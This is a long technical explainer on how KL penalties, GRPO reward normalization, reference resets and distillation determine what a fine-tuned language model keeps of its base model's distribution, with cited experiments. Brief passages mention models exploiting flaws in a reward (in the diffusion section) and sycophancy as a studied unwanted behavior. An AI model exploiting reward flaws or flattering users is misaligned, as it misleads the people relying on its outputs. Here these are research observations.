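| Adds βk3 to the loss | −β(1 − π_ref/π) | Forward KL |

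The log-ratio, in the second row, is the simplest unbiased estimate of the reverse KL, but as a loss it contributes the same constant for every response, so on average it has no effect. A developer could monitor the log-ratio throughout a run without the penalty keeping the policy near the base model.

The analysis so far treats the whole response as one choice, but GRPO code often computes k3 separately for each token and averages the results. The gradient then omits each token's effect on later penalties. At each history, training stops changing the next-token probabilities when they satisfy the forward-KL formula with the token's expected final reward in place of r. Two whole responses with the same reward may therefore not keep their base ratio, although two next tokens with the same expected reward do.

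The earlier example with first tokens A and B shows how large the effect can be. The base model succeeds 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B, so its successful responses begin with A and B in a ratio of 1:9. If one further token decides success and β = 0.1, per-token k3 changes the ratio to about 1:2.3, and per-token k2 changes it to almost 1:1. Subtracting the whole response's log-ratio from its reward keeps the ratio at 1:9.

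### Entropy bonuses and normalized rewards

Some developers add an entropy bonus, ηH(π), to a reverse-KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) exp( r(y)/(β+η) ).

The exponent on π_ref is below 1, so the bonus moves the base model's probability ratios closer to 1, even between responses with equal reward. If η equals β, the 4:1 ratio of "colour" to "color" among the correct answers becomes 2:1.

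GRPO changes the reward. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the mean has only a small effect, multiplying the reward's gradient by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of responses in the group. When G is 8, this is equivalent to raising β by 14%.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. A response's expected normalized reward depends on its own reward and on how often the policy earns each possible reward, but not on which response it is. Responses with equal rewards therefore have the same c(y) from the reward, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, with either direction of the KL penalty.

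Normalization does change the effective strength of the penalty, by an amount that differs between prompts. With rewards of 1 and 0 and groups of eight, it raises the effective difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect response from 1 to about 1.86 when the policy succeeds half the time. When success is very rare or nearly certain, the difference approaches √7, or 2.65. With groups of 64, it can reach 7.9. The optimum is therefore a tilted distribution with a smaller β than the configured one, and the reduction is greatest on the easiest and hardest prompts.

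Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation preserves exact ties but can turn near-ties into large differences. Suppose a learned reward model scores "color" 0.01 higher than "colour". While wrong answers are common, they account for most of the standard deviation, so the normalized difference between the spellings stays small. Once the policy gives only correct answers, the reward varies only with spelling, and the normalized rewards for the two spellings differ by at least 2 in any group that contains both. The accidental preference of 0.01 then has as much influence on training as the difference between right and wrong answers had earlier.

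### Replacing the reference during training

Many recipes periodically replace the reference with the latest policy. If each round reaches its exact optimum, the first produces π_ref exp(r/β), renormalized, and the second multiplies that by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the policy is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( k r(y)/β ).

This is the tilted distribution with β/k in place of β. Ten rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, and responses with equal reward keep their base ratio after every round. The effective objective therefore depends on the number of resets, so the β in the configuration file does not alone determine how far the policy can move from the original model.

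Real training rounds are inexact, and resetting the reference model to the latest policy after each round makes their errors permanent. If each round accidentally raised the ratio of "colour" to "color" by 10%, ten rounds would change it from 4:1 to about 10:1. A penalty towards the original base model would oppose this change, but a penalty towards the latest policy would help preserve the changed ratio.

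The argument for resets concerns the path of training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure a policy's coverage by how many attempts it needs, on average, to produce a best response. In a problem they construct, the base model gives a best response at least one time in six. Even with exact gradients and a separate logit for each response, training with a fixed reference first makes the best response extremely rare, while the average reward keeps rising. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the highest reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε.

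A stronger penalty would prevent this loss but would also keep the final reward too low. With resets, each round can use a strong penalty and make a small improvement. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round ends close enough to its optimum, the shortfall in reward after T rounds is at most β log(2C)/T, where C is the base model's average number of attempts. They also prove that, on most prompts, every intermediate policy gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did. For 100 rounds, this bound covers only 79% of prompts.

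This result doesn't show that resets preserve the base model's distribution. Coverage measures the total probability of all the best responses, so a policy that always writes "color" has perfect coverage on the ruby prompt. The guarantees for complete algorithms also assume a simple model, in which training adjusts one layer of weights on top of fixed features.

The developers of the Kimi models use resets with a different loss. In the form that Huang and colleagues analyze, training minimizes the average of

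( β log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − r(y) + b )²

over responses from the latest reference, π_t. If b is β log Z for that reference, the minimum is the tilted distribution. Kimi K2 uses the average reward instead, which is easier to estimate but lower. This adds a term to the loss that favors staying near π_t.

At the minimum of the loss, responses with equal rewards still keep their ratio, but the tilt toward higher rewards is weaker than in π*. With two responses that start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, the better response gets a probability of 0.714 at β = 1, where π* gives 0.731. At β = 0.1, its odds are about 300:1 instead of 22,000:1. The approximation is therefore good when each round makes only a small change.

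In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train image generators without estimating Z. They subtract the group average from both the rewards and the log-ratios, which cancels Z exactly. Their method uses a moving reference, but they report that a reference that follows the policy too closely allows drift and encourages the model to exploit flaws in the reward, so they add a KL penalty towards the fixed pretrained model.

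We can work out what a fixed anchor does when both penalties are reverse KL, with weight β₁ for the moving reference and β₂ for the original model. Each round's optimum is proportional to

π_t^(β₁/(β₁+β₂)) π_ref^(β₂/(β₁+β₂)) exp( r/(β₁+β₂) ).

The policy stops changing from round to round when it equals π_ref exp(r/β₂), renormalized. So β₂ determines the final policy, and β₁ affects only the speed of training. The anchor also gradually corrects errors in the ratios between tied responses. But Zhu and colleagues anchor to a version of the pretrained model with stronger prompt guidance, so their method would preserve that version's ratios.

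### Penalizing only some responses or prompts

An ordinary KL penalty preserves some of the base model's mistakes along with its correct answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* therefore proposes CoKL, which compares the trained model with the base model only after conditioning both on a correct response. The objective is the success rate minus β times the forward KL between these conditioned distributions. At every positive β, its optimum is the base model conditioned on a correct response. The optimum under the ordinary penalty, π*, only approaches this distribution as β goes to 0.

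The paper stresses that a full KL penalty always leaves some errors. With reverse KL, these errors are often negligible. For example, with a base success rate of 10% and β = 0.1, π* is correct 99.96% of the time. CoKL's more practical advantage is that a developer can use a strong penalty to preserve variety without giving up correctness.

To test it, the researchers trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, applying the penalty to mathematics prompts during the second stage. A mathematics score of 100 means no loss during chat training, and 0 means as much loss as without a penalty. A chat score of 100 means as much improvement as without a penalty. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

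| Penalty during chat training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Reverse KL on all responses | 26 | 102 |
| Forward KL on all responses | 73 | 98 |
| Log loss on the base model's correct responses | 73 | 98 |
| CoKL | 75 | 101 |

The direction of the divergence mattered far more than restricting it to correct responses. In the 4-billion-parameter model, CoKL scored 45.8 on mathematics and full forward KL 45.3, while full reverse KL did worse than no penalty. These scores measure accuracy, not whether the correct solutions kept their proportions. A separate test on a small artificial task measured those proportions. Among runs that were correct about 96% of the time, CoKL kept the distribution over correct actions closest to the base model's.

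A developer can also choose which prompts to protect. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, studies problems that a base model solves only occasionally. If the success rate is 1%, there is a 92% chance that all eight attempts in a group fail. They then receive the same reward, so their normalized rewards are zero. Meanwhile, updates from other prompts can make the rare correct solution disappear.

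Zhou's method, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, samples eight responses from the base model for each prompt. If at least one is correct, the prompt gets the ordinary GRPO loss without a KL penalty, and any policy that is always correct on it is optimal, as at β = 0. If none is correct, the prompt gets only a KL penalty towards the base model, so the optimum is the base model itself, including its mistakes.

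Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with three random seeds:

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0% | 73.0% |

Zhou reports that, on another set of 3,000 problems, the model trained with GRPO could no longer solve 654 that the base model rarely solved, compared with 91 for the anchored version. These counts may be unreliable, because an appendix table lists only 201 lost problems for GRPO across all difficulty levels.

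Zhou puts the penalty in the loss as the average log-ratio on sampled tokens. If the code differentiates that expression directly, this is the k1 estimator again, and the anchor has almost no average effect. The anchored run solved 73.2% within 256 attempts, compared with 70.5% for a matching control run that left out the protected prompts and 70.3% for a run with an ordinary KL penalty on every prompt, at β = 0.035. The anchored run's lead over the control suggests that the anchor did something, but each figure comes from one run.

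### Learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning targets the distribution of the examples, whatever the base model was. If the people who wrote the examples used "color" nine times in ten, so does the optimal policy. It also has to distinguish the histories that the demonstrators continued differently, rather than those that the base model continued differently. The base model affects the result only through where training starts and how the network generalizes to prompts without examples.

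The source of the training examples therefore determines what the trained model retains of the base model's distribution. As GX-Chen and colleagues note, π* minimizes log loss on samples from π*, although drawing such samples is usually hard.

On-policy self-distillation uses demonstrations differently. The model, acting as a student, writes a response. The same model, acting as a teacher, sees a correct demonstration in its context and assigns probabilities to the student's tokens. Training then moves the student towards the teacher. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* derives the optimum for a fixed teacher and an added KL penalty of weight β:

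π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( E[ log( π_ref(y|d) / π_ref(y) ) ] / (1 + β) ),

where the expectation runs over demonstrations d. The reward does not appear in this formula. It matters only because it determines which demonstrations the teacher sees. Two correct responses keep their base ratio only if the demonstrations raise their log-probabilities equally on average.

Suppose the demonstrations for the ruby prompt are the model's own correct answers, so 80% of them use "colour", and that seeing one spelling triples the teacher's odds of using it. The log-odds of "colour" then rise by an average of 0.6 log 3, or 0.66. At β = 0, the ratio between the spellings goes from 4:1 to 7.7:1. If the new model supplies both the teacher and the demonstrations for a second round, the ratio becomes about 18:1. At β = 1, the first round would end at 5.6:1.

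The paper's experiments fit this account. In an artificial task with two equally rewarded regions, self-distillation settled on one region at every β tested, while GRPO covered both whenever it had a KL penalty. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs in which some correct routes were shorter than others. The self-distilled model did well on a single attempt, but extra attempts added little because it kept choosing the same kinds of route. It failed on graphs where many of the usual routes were blocked. The teacher in these experiments changed along with the student, so the results reflect repeated rounds of distillation, not just the fixed-teacher optimum.

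### The values of β in published recipes

DeepSeekMath, the 2024 work that introduced GRPO, used β = 0.04. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used β = 0.001. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two openly published recipes from the same year, dropped the KL penalty, so their losses have the many equally good optima described earlier for β = 0.

Putting these numbers into the formula for π* would be misleading. For a prompt that the base model answers correctly half the time, π* at β = 0.04 is wrong about once in 72 billion attempts. If we treat the response as one choice, the optimum with the k3 penalty is wrong 2% of the time at β = 0.04 and 0.05% of the time at β = 0.001. Normalizing the rewards and using resets both lower these error rates. Huang and colleagues say both DeepSeek procedures use resets.

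Work from 2026 follows no single convention. Zhou's GRPO baseline has no KL penalty. Huang and colleagues list two methods from that year, OAPL and KARL, that use the Kimi-style loss. Some versions of that loss also reset the reference. They find little consistency among the leading open models, even in the objective used for training. Identifying a recipe's target therefore requires knowing its estimator, reward scaling and reset schedule as well as its β.

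## Checking what a trained network kept

We can work out from a recipe's loss which policy training aims at, but not whether a particular network reached it. We can check this by comparing the network's probabilities with those from the formula for π*. This is hard with ordinary text, because we can't calculate the soft values or list everything about a history that the base model uses. Li and colleagues therefore made the comparison in small hidden Markov worlds, where exact calculation is possible, and then repeated part of it in open language models.

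### The experiment

The main world, described earlier, has a task variable that determines the reward and a nuisance variable that affects whether a token contains u or v. It has six tokens, one with u and one with v for each of the task variable's three values.

Li and colleagues first trained four-layer transformers to predict sequences from this world. After 40,000 steps, the average loss was within 0.0005 of the lowest possible value. A special query token appeared at random positions in these sequences, and the models learned to predict the token after it like any other.

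In the second stage, the reward for answering a query depends only on the task variable, so a token with u and its partner with v earn the same reward. The base model assigns higher probability to one or the other depending on earlier symbols, much as a language model assigns higher probability to "colour" or "color" depending on the spelling earlier in an essay.

This stage lasted 5,000 steps. The methods included supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO and reinforcement learning with the exact gradient of the expected reward. The exact gradient has no sampling noise, so if training with it misses the optimum, sampling noise is not the cause. Li and colleagues recorded their criteria and predictions before each batch of runs, and they report two predictions that failed.

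### Decodability, use and variance

Li and colleagues measured three properties of the nuisance information in each trained network and divided each result by the base model's value:

- **Decodability.** They fitted a linear probe, which predicts the nuisance part of the exact belief state from the network's activations, and tested it on new sequences.
- **Use.** They built pairs of sequences with the same task symbols but different nuisance symbols. The expected rewards are the same for both sequences, so any difference in the policy's answers comes from the nuisance information.
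- **Share of variance.** They calculated how much of the variation in the activations the nuisance belief explains.

Information counts as erased if a probe can no longer recover it. It counts as rerouted if a probe can recover it but the decision no longer depends on it, and as rescaled if the decision still depends on it but it takes up less of the variance.

A drop in variance alone doesn't show that a network has lost information. Suppose one layer represents the essay's earlier spelling as a number. If training divides this number by 10 and the next layer multiplies it by 10, the number's variance in the first layer falls a hundredfold, but the network computes the same function. Li and colleagues prove that the next layer can undo any invertible linear change to a layer's activations. Such a change can redistribute the variance almost arbitrarily without affecting the output or the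 accuracy of the best linear probe.

They also made such a change in trained networks, shrinking the nuisance signal to a tenth of its size and compensating for it afterwards. The signal's share of the variance changed by a factor of 20 to 100, while its decodability and the network's use of it stayed the same to numerical precision.

Probes can also mislead when researchers penalize large probe weights, as many do, because reading a faint signal requires large weights. When Li and colleagues shrank a perfectly preserved signal to 3% of its size, an ordinary probe's R² (the share of variation the probe predicts) stayed at 0.954, while a penalized probe's R² fell to 0.139.

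Reusing the base model's probe on the trained network is also unreliable, because training can move information to different directions in the activations. At β = 0.04, the directions carrying the nuisance information rotated by 20 to 77 degrees. The old probe failed, but a new one recovered the information. A fair test therefore requires fitting a new, unpenalized probe to each network.

A variable is harder to use when it accounts for only a small share of the variance. Li and colleagues froze each network and trained a new linear output layer on a task that required the nuisance variable. Training took 154 to 244 steps with the base model and 233 to 432 after training with a KL penalty. After supervised fine-tuning, 2,000 steps were not enough.

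### Small networks with and without a penalty

Li and colleagues compared a policy with π* by plotting the policy's log-odds between two tied tokens against the base model's, with one point for each history, and fitting a line. The formula for π* implies a slope of 1 and no offset at every β. If the base model favors u over v by 3:1 after some history, then with no offset, a slope of 1 keeps the odds at 3:1 and a slope of 2 makes them 9:1.

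When β was 0.04 or higher, the slope was between 0.93 and 1.02 for the exact gradient, GRPO and DPO. The table gives all the measurements relative to the base model. The "visible" part of the nuisance information affects the base model's next-token probabilities, and the "invisible" part affects only later tokens.

| Training | Slope | Use | Visible part decodable | Invisible part decodable | Share of variance |
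|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Exact gradient or GRPO at β = 0.04, and DPO | 0.96–1.00 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| GRPO or REINFORCE, no penalty | 0.43–0.59 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 0.15–0.22 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, long weight decay | – | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
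| Exact gradient at β = 0.04, long weight decay | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

(REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. The last two rows come from a single pretrained network, and the others average over three.)

The exact optimum would have a use of 1 at every β, but at β = 0.04 the trained networks reached only 0.78 to 0.92. The measure of use weights all six tokens equally, including those the policy almost never chooses, whereas the slope covers only the most likely pair. Errors on very rare tokens hardly change the objective, which probably explains the gap.

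The design without ties gave a more exact test. Swapping the nuisance information changed the trained policies by a total variation distance of 0.154, 0.070 and 0.009 at β = 1, 0.3 and 0.04. These distances match the earlier predictions to within about 0.001.

Supervised fine-tuning affected the policy's decisions very differently. In one comparison, where the demonstrator always gave the same token for each value of the task variable, the fine-tuned network earned an average reward of 0.693, almost the same as the 0.691 from reinforcement learning at β = 1. The visible part was still decodable at 0.98 of the base level, but the decision used the nuisance information at only 0.15. The same network's ordinary next-token predictions still responded to it at 0.56, so the network still contained the information. The fine-tuned policy copied the demonstrator's choice between tied tokens instead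 of the base model's.

Without a KL penalty, the slope fell to 0.43 with GRPO and 0.12 with the exact gradient. The exact-gradient runs also added about 6.1 to the log-odds in favor of one token. In those runs, base odds of 3:1 for that token became about 510:1, and base odds of 1:3 became about 390:1. So the policy chose almost the same way after every history, although a probe could still recover the visible part at 0.96 to 0.97 of the base level.

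With GRPO, the trained network switched from following the base model's preferences to ignoring them at a β between 0.003 and 0.02. DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04 is above this range and DeepSeek-R1's 0.001 is below it, but the comparison is rough because Li and colleagues calculated the exact reverse KL, whereas code that differentiates the k3 estimate penalizes the forward KL.

Erasing the information required much stronger pressure. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a computation that the loss doesn't maintain gradually fades. Li and colleagues applied very strong weight decay for 50,000 steps. During supervised fine-tuning, the decodability of the invisible part fell to 0.69 of the base level after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 after 50,000, while the visible part stayed at 0.90. With a KL penalty at β = 0.04, the visible part and the slope both stayed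 at 0.99 under the same weight decay. A reward that ignores some information therefore doesn't by itself erase it from the network.

Li and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which carry a running summary instead of rereading earlier tokens. They expected these networks to keep more of the information that the optimal policy doesn't need, but the networks kept less. After supervised fine-tuning, a probe could recover about half of the invisible part from the running summary, but the network's later predictions used it at about 1% of the base level. In the entangled world, where updating the task probabilities requires the nuisance information, the recurrent networks kept using it after every kind of training.

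### Why the unpenalized runs drifted

Sinha and colleagues derived an equation for a model with a separate logit for each outcome. It implies that training without a penalty amplifies existing preferences between tied answers. Li and colleagues predicted this too, but the other prediction failed. In the main world, GRPO's slope rose to between 1.09 and 1.18 in the first 250 steps, but then fell below 1 before the policy had finished learning to earn the reward.

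A network uses the same parameters for many histories, so an update that favors the token u after one history can also favor it after others. Any small initial bias towards one token then grows for all histories at once. The drift also occurred with the exact gradient, so sampling noise didn't cause it. When Li and colleagues trained only the output layer, the drift didn't occur within 5,000 steps, which suggests that it depends on changes to the features shared by different histories.

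All 48 repeats of the unpenalized runs in the main world collapsed. The pretrained network nearly always determined which token won. In 17 of 18 combinations of network, task value and algorithm, all eight random seeds ended with the same winner. But the winner matched the base model's average preference in only five of nine cases, so that preference didn't reliably predict the winner.

Sharing parameters also makes a small KL penalty more effective. With a separate logit for each response, a policy that has almost eliminated one of two tied answers returns to the base ratio very slowly. In a shared network, the base model usually has a strong preference for the losing token after some histories. The policy still gives both tokens substantial probability there, so the penalty has a strong gradient. Correcting the bias toward the winning token after those histories also reduces it after the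 others.

### Belief states in language models

These experiments have little relevance to language models unless such models represent belief states. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested this in six open models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov process and trained linear probes to recover the belief state. They designed 30 of the 40 processes for the study, so the models were unlikely to have seen those 30 in training.

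The best probe's R² was between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the belief state better than the true next-token probabilities did, so they also contained information relevant to later tokens. For the other two, the probes may have recovered only the next-token probabilities, from which one can often estimate the belief state.

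Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief state in the activations at the last ten positions with a different one. In the last third of the layers, this moved the models' predictions towards those implied by the new belief state. Inserting an unrelated belief state did not have this effect. It is unclear whether the models use the extra information about later tokens when they reach those tokens. Some results were weak in the smallest model, which sometimes predicted no better than a rule based on the last letter alone.

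Li and colleagues applied the same procedure to three Qwen models, comparing each base model with its released post-trained version. The best R² changed by at most 0.05 for the belief state and, apart from three exceptions in the smallest model, by at most 0.06 for its invisible part. The effective rank of the activations, which measures how many directions share the variance, fell by 12% to 19% in the later half of the network. The invisible part's share of the variance rose by 9% to 40%. Someone who looked only at the fall in effective rank could have concluded that post-training had removed this information.

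This comparison shows that the information was still decodable, but not whether the models used it in their decisions or kept the base model's ratios in their answers. To test the ratios, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models read a sequence from the main world, written with six letters, and predicted a letter at each query. As in the small networks, the reward depended only on the task value, so each correct letter earned the same reward as one other letter.

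Without a KL penalty, the language models' log-odds between tied letters grew to ten to twenty times the base model's. Multiplying log-odds by ten turns odds of 3:1 into about 59,000:1. Unlike the small transformers, the language models still followed the history. Training for 5,000 steps instead of 1,000 raised the slope from 15.0 to 17.4.

At β = 0.3 and above, the slope overshot and then returned to between 1.00 and 1.08 within 1,000 steps. At β = 0.04, it was still about 6 to 9 after 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues continued one of these runs, and its slope returned to the base model's level between steps 4,000 and 10,000. A developer who stopped at step 1,000 would have had the right loss but a policy far from its optimum.

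Part of the overshoot comes from GRPO dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward. At β = 0.04, the slope reached 9.4 with ordinary GRPO, 4.5 without this division, and 3.2 with the exact gradient.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports that GRPO amplifies imbalances between correct responses, in this case grouped by reasoning strategy. Li and colleagues don't know why their language models amplified preferences while their small transformers collapsed. Neither training length nor the choice of parameters to train explained the difference.

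The evidence that trained networks reach π* is strong for the small worlds and limited for language models. Every decision was a single token that didn't affect the later context, and the controlled language-model runs used artificial sequences and two models from one family. A linear probe would also miss information that a network kept in nonlinear form. The results come from one October 2026 preprint, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Testing whole responses to ordinary prompts would be more informative than testing another small world.

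### Rewriting or reweighting

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, compared how DPO and supervised fine-tuning affect the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They studied two unwanted behaviors, getting stuck in repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion regardless of its merits). For each behavior, they selected a few dozen internal units that predicted it and found the main directions in which those units' activations varied while it occurred. They then measured how much these directions overlapped with the base model's, on a scale where 1 means identical.

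The average overlap was 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after supervised fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues applied DPO after supervised fine-tuning, it didn't restore the base model's directions. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the internal structure behind a behavior, while reward optimization mostly changes how the model uses the existing structure. Their controlled runs support this for DPO, but none of the runs used reinforcement learning with fresh samples.

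DPO also changed the models' behavior less than supervised training did. Wang and colleagues trained separate models to become more or less sycophantic. On their first measure of sycophancy, the two supervised models scored 0.886 and 0.442, while the two DPO models scored 0.370 and 0.342. The smaller change in behavior may be part of the reason DPO moved the directions less. Comparing the two methods at equal behavioral change would test this.

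Finding out whether a policy kept the base model's ratios requires comparing the probabilities of its outputs, because the overlap also does not measure what the policy kept. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a KL penalty preserved the base model's log-odds even though the directions carrying the relevant information rotated by as much as 77 degrees. Conversely, the supervised models stopped using information that was still almost fully decodable.

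### Does unpenalized training stay close by itself?

Many recent recipes have no KL penalty, so it matters whether reinforcement learning stays close to the base model without one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that it does, claiming that among all the policies that solve a new task, training on the model's own samples leads to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. If every response is either right or wrong and the policy is unrestricted, that policy is the base model conditioned on a correct response, which is also the limit of π* as β approaches 0. Correct responses would then keep their relative probabilities from the base model without any penalty.

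The theorem describes training as alternating between conditioning the current policy on the response being correct and fitting a new policy to the resulting distribution by minimizing log loss. It assumes finitely many responses, rewards of 0 and 1, and an exponential family of policies, in which log-probabilities depend linearly on the parameters apart from normalization. The family must contain a policy that is always correct. Each fit must be exact, or the errors of all the fits must have a finite sum.

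Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't form such a family, and that training may therefore not reach the closest policy. The condition on the fits is a problem even for much simpler models. Policy-gradient training takes only a small step towards the conditioned distribution before sampling again from the updated policy.

The model in the earlier example, with correct answers at probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, a wrong answer at 0.5, and one logit for each, is an exponential family. An exact fit would reach the 4:1 ratio in one round, but following the gradient leads to 93:1 by the time 99.9% of answers are correct. The error of each fit is at least the policy's remaining error rate, which shrinks only as 1/t after t steps. The sum of these errors is infinite, so the theorem doesn't apply.

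The claim does hold for some algorithms, such as natural policy gradient, which corrects each update for how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. In the one-logit model, it raises the log-probabilities of tied answers by the same amount, so their ratio stays at 4:1. Li and colleagues point out that it moves the policy along the path π* follows as β falls.

The experiments in *RL's Razor* support the weaker claim that reinforcement learning usually keeps a model closer to its base model than supervised fine-tuning on answers it didn't generate. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They used no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning lost much less of their earlier ability than the supervised ones.

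A comparison of four methods on the science questions suggests that forgetting depends mainly on where the training responses come from. The two methods that trained on the model's own samples led to little forgetting, whether or not they also used wrong answers. The two that used fixed outside data led to more.

In a small task called ParityMNIST, a network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so an image of a 4 has five correct labels. The base network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, so forgetting could be measured on those pictures. The divergence KL(π_ref || π) on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models.

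Other studies also find that reinforcement learning forgets less, but they are less clear about why. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the difference to reverse KL. In its simulations, supervised fine-tuning can forget less when the starting policy has a single peak, while reinforcement learning holds up better when it has several. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with training a student on its own outputs under a teacher's guidance. Both methods moved the model almost equally far by a different measure of distance, but it retained 83% of its earlier performance after supervised fine-tuning and 95% after training on its own outputs. A single distance may therefore not be enough to predict forgetting.

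Li and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning moved networks much farther from the base model. At the same reward, their fine-tuned networks had 22 to 24 times the KL divergence of π*. Contrary to *RL's Razor*, they found that unpenalized training did not reach the closest correct policy in either small transformers or language models.

A policy can stay fairly close to the base model and still lose the base model's ratios between correct answers. In the example with one logit for each answer, the closest policy that is always correct has a divergence of 0.69 from the base model. Changing the ratio between its correct answers from 4:1 to 93:1 raises the divergence only to 0.87, while always giving the rarer correct answer raises it to 2.30. A supervised model trained on the rarer answer would therefore be much farther from the base model than the 93:1 policy, even though that policy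 has almost dropped one of the two answers. Benchmarks that only check correctness would not detect the change in ratio.

Results on ParityMNIST are evidence that reinforcement learning did not reach the correct policy closest to the base network's. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the distribution of correct labels closest to the base network's and trained another network on labels drawn from it. That network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. By their account, the two would have forgotten equally if they had reached the same distribution.

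A more direct test on the same task would be to check whether the network still gives nearly equal probabilities to the five labels of the correct parity after reinforcement learning. Pretraining used these labels equally often, so a base network that learned this well gives them nearly equal probabilities. The always-correct policy closest to that base network does the same.
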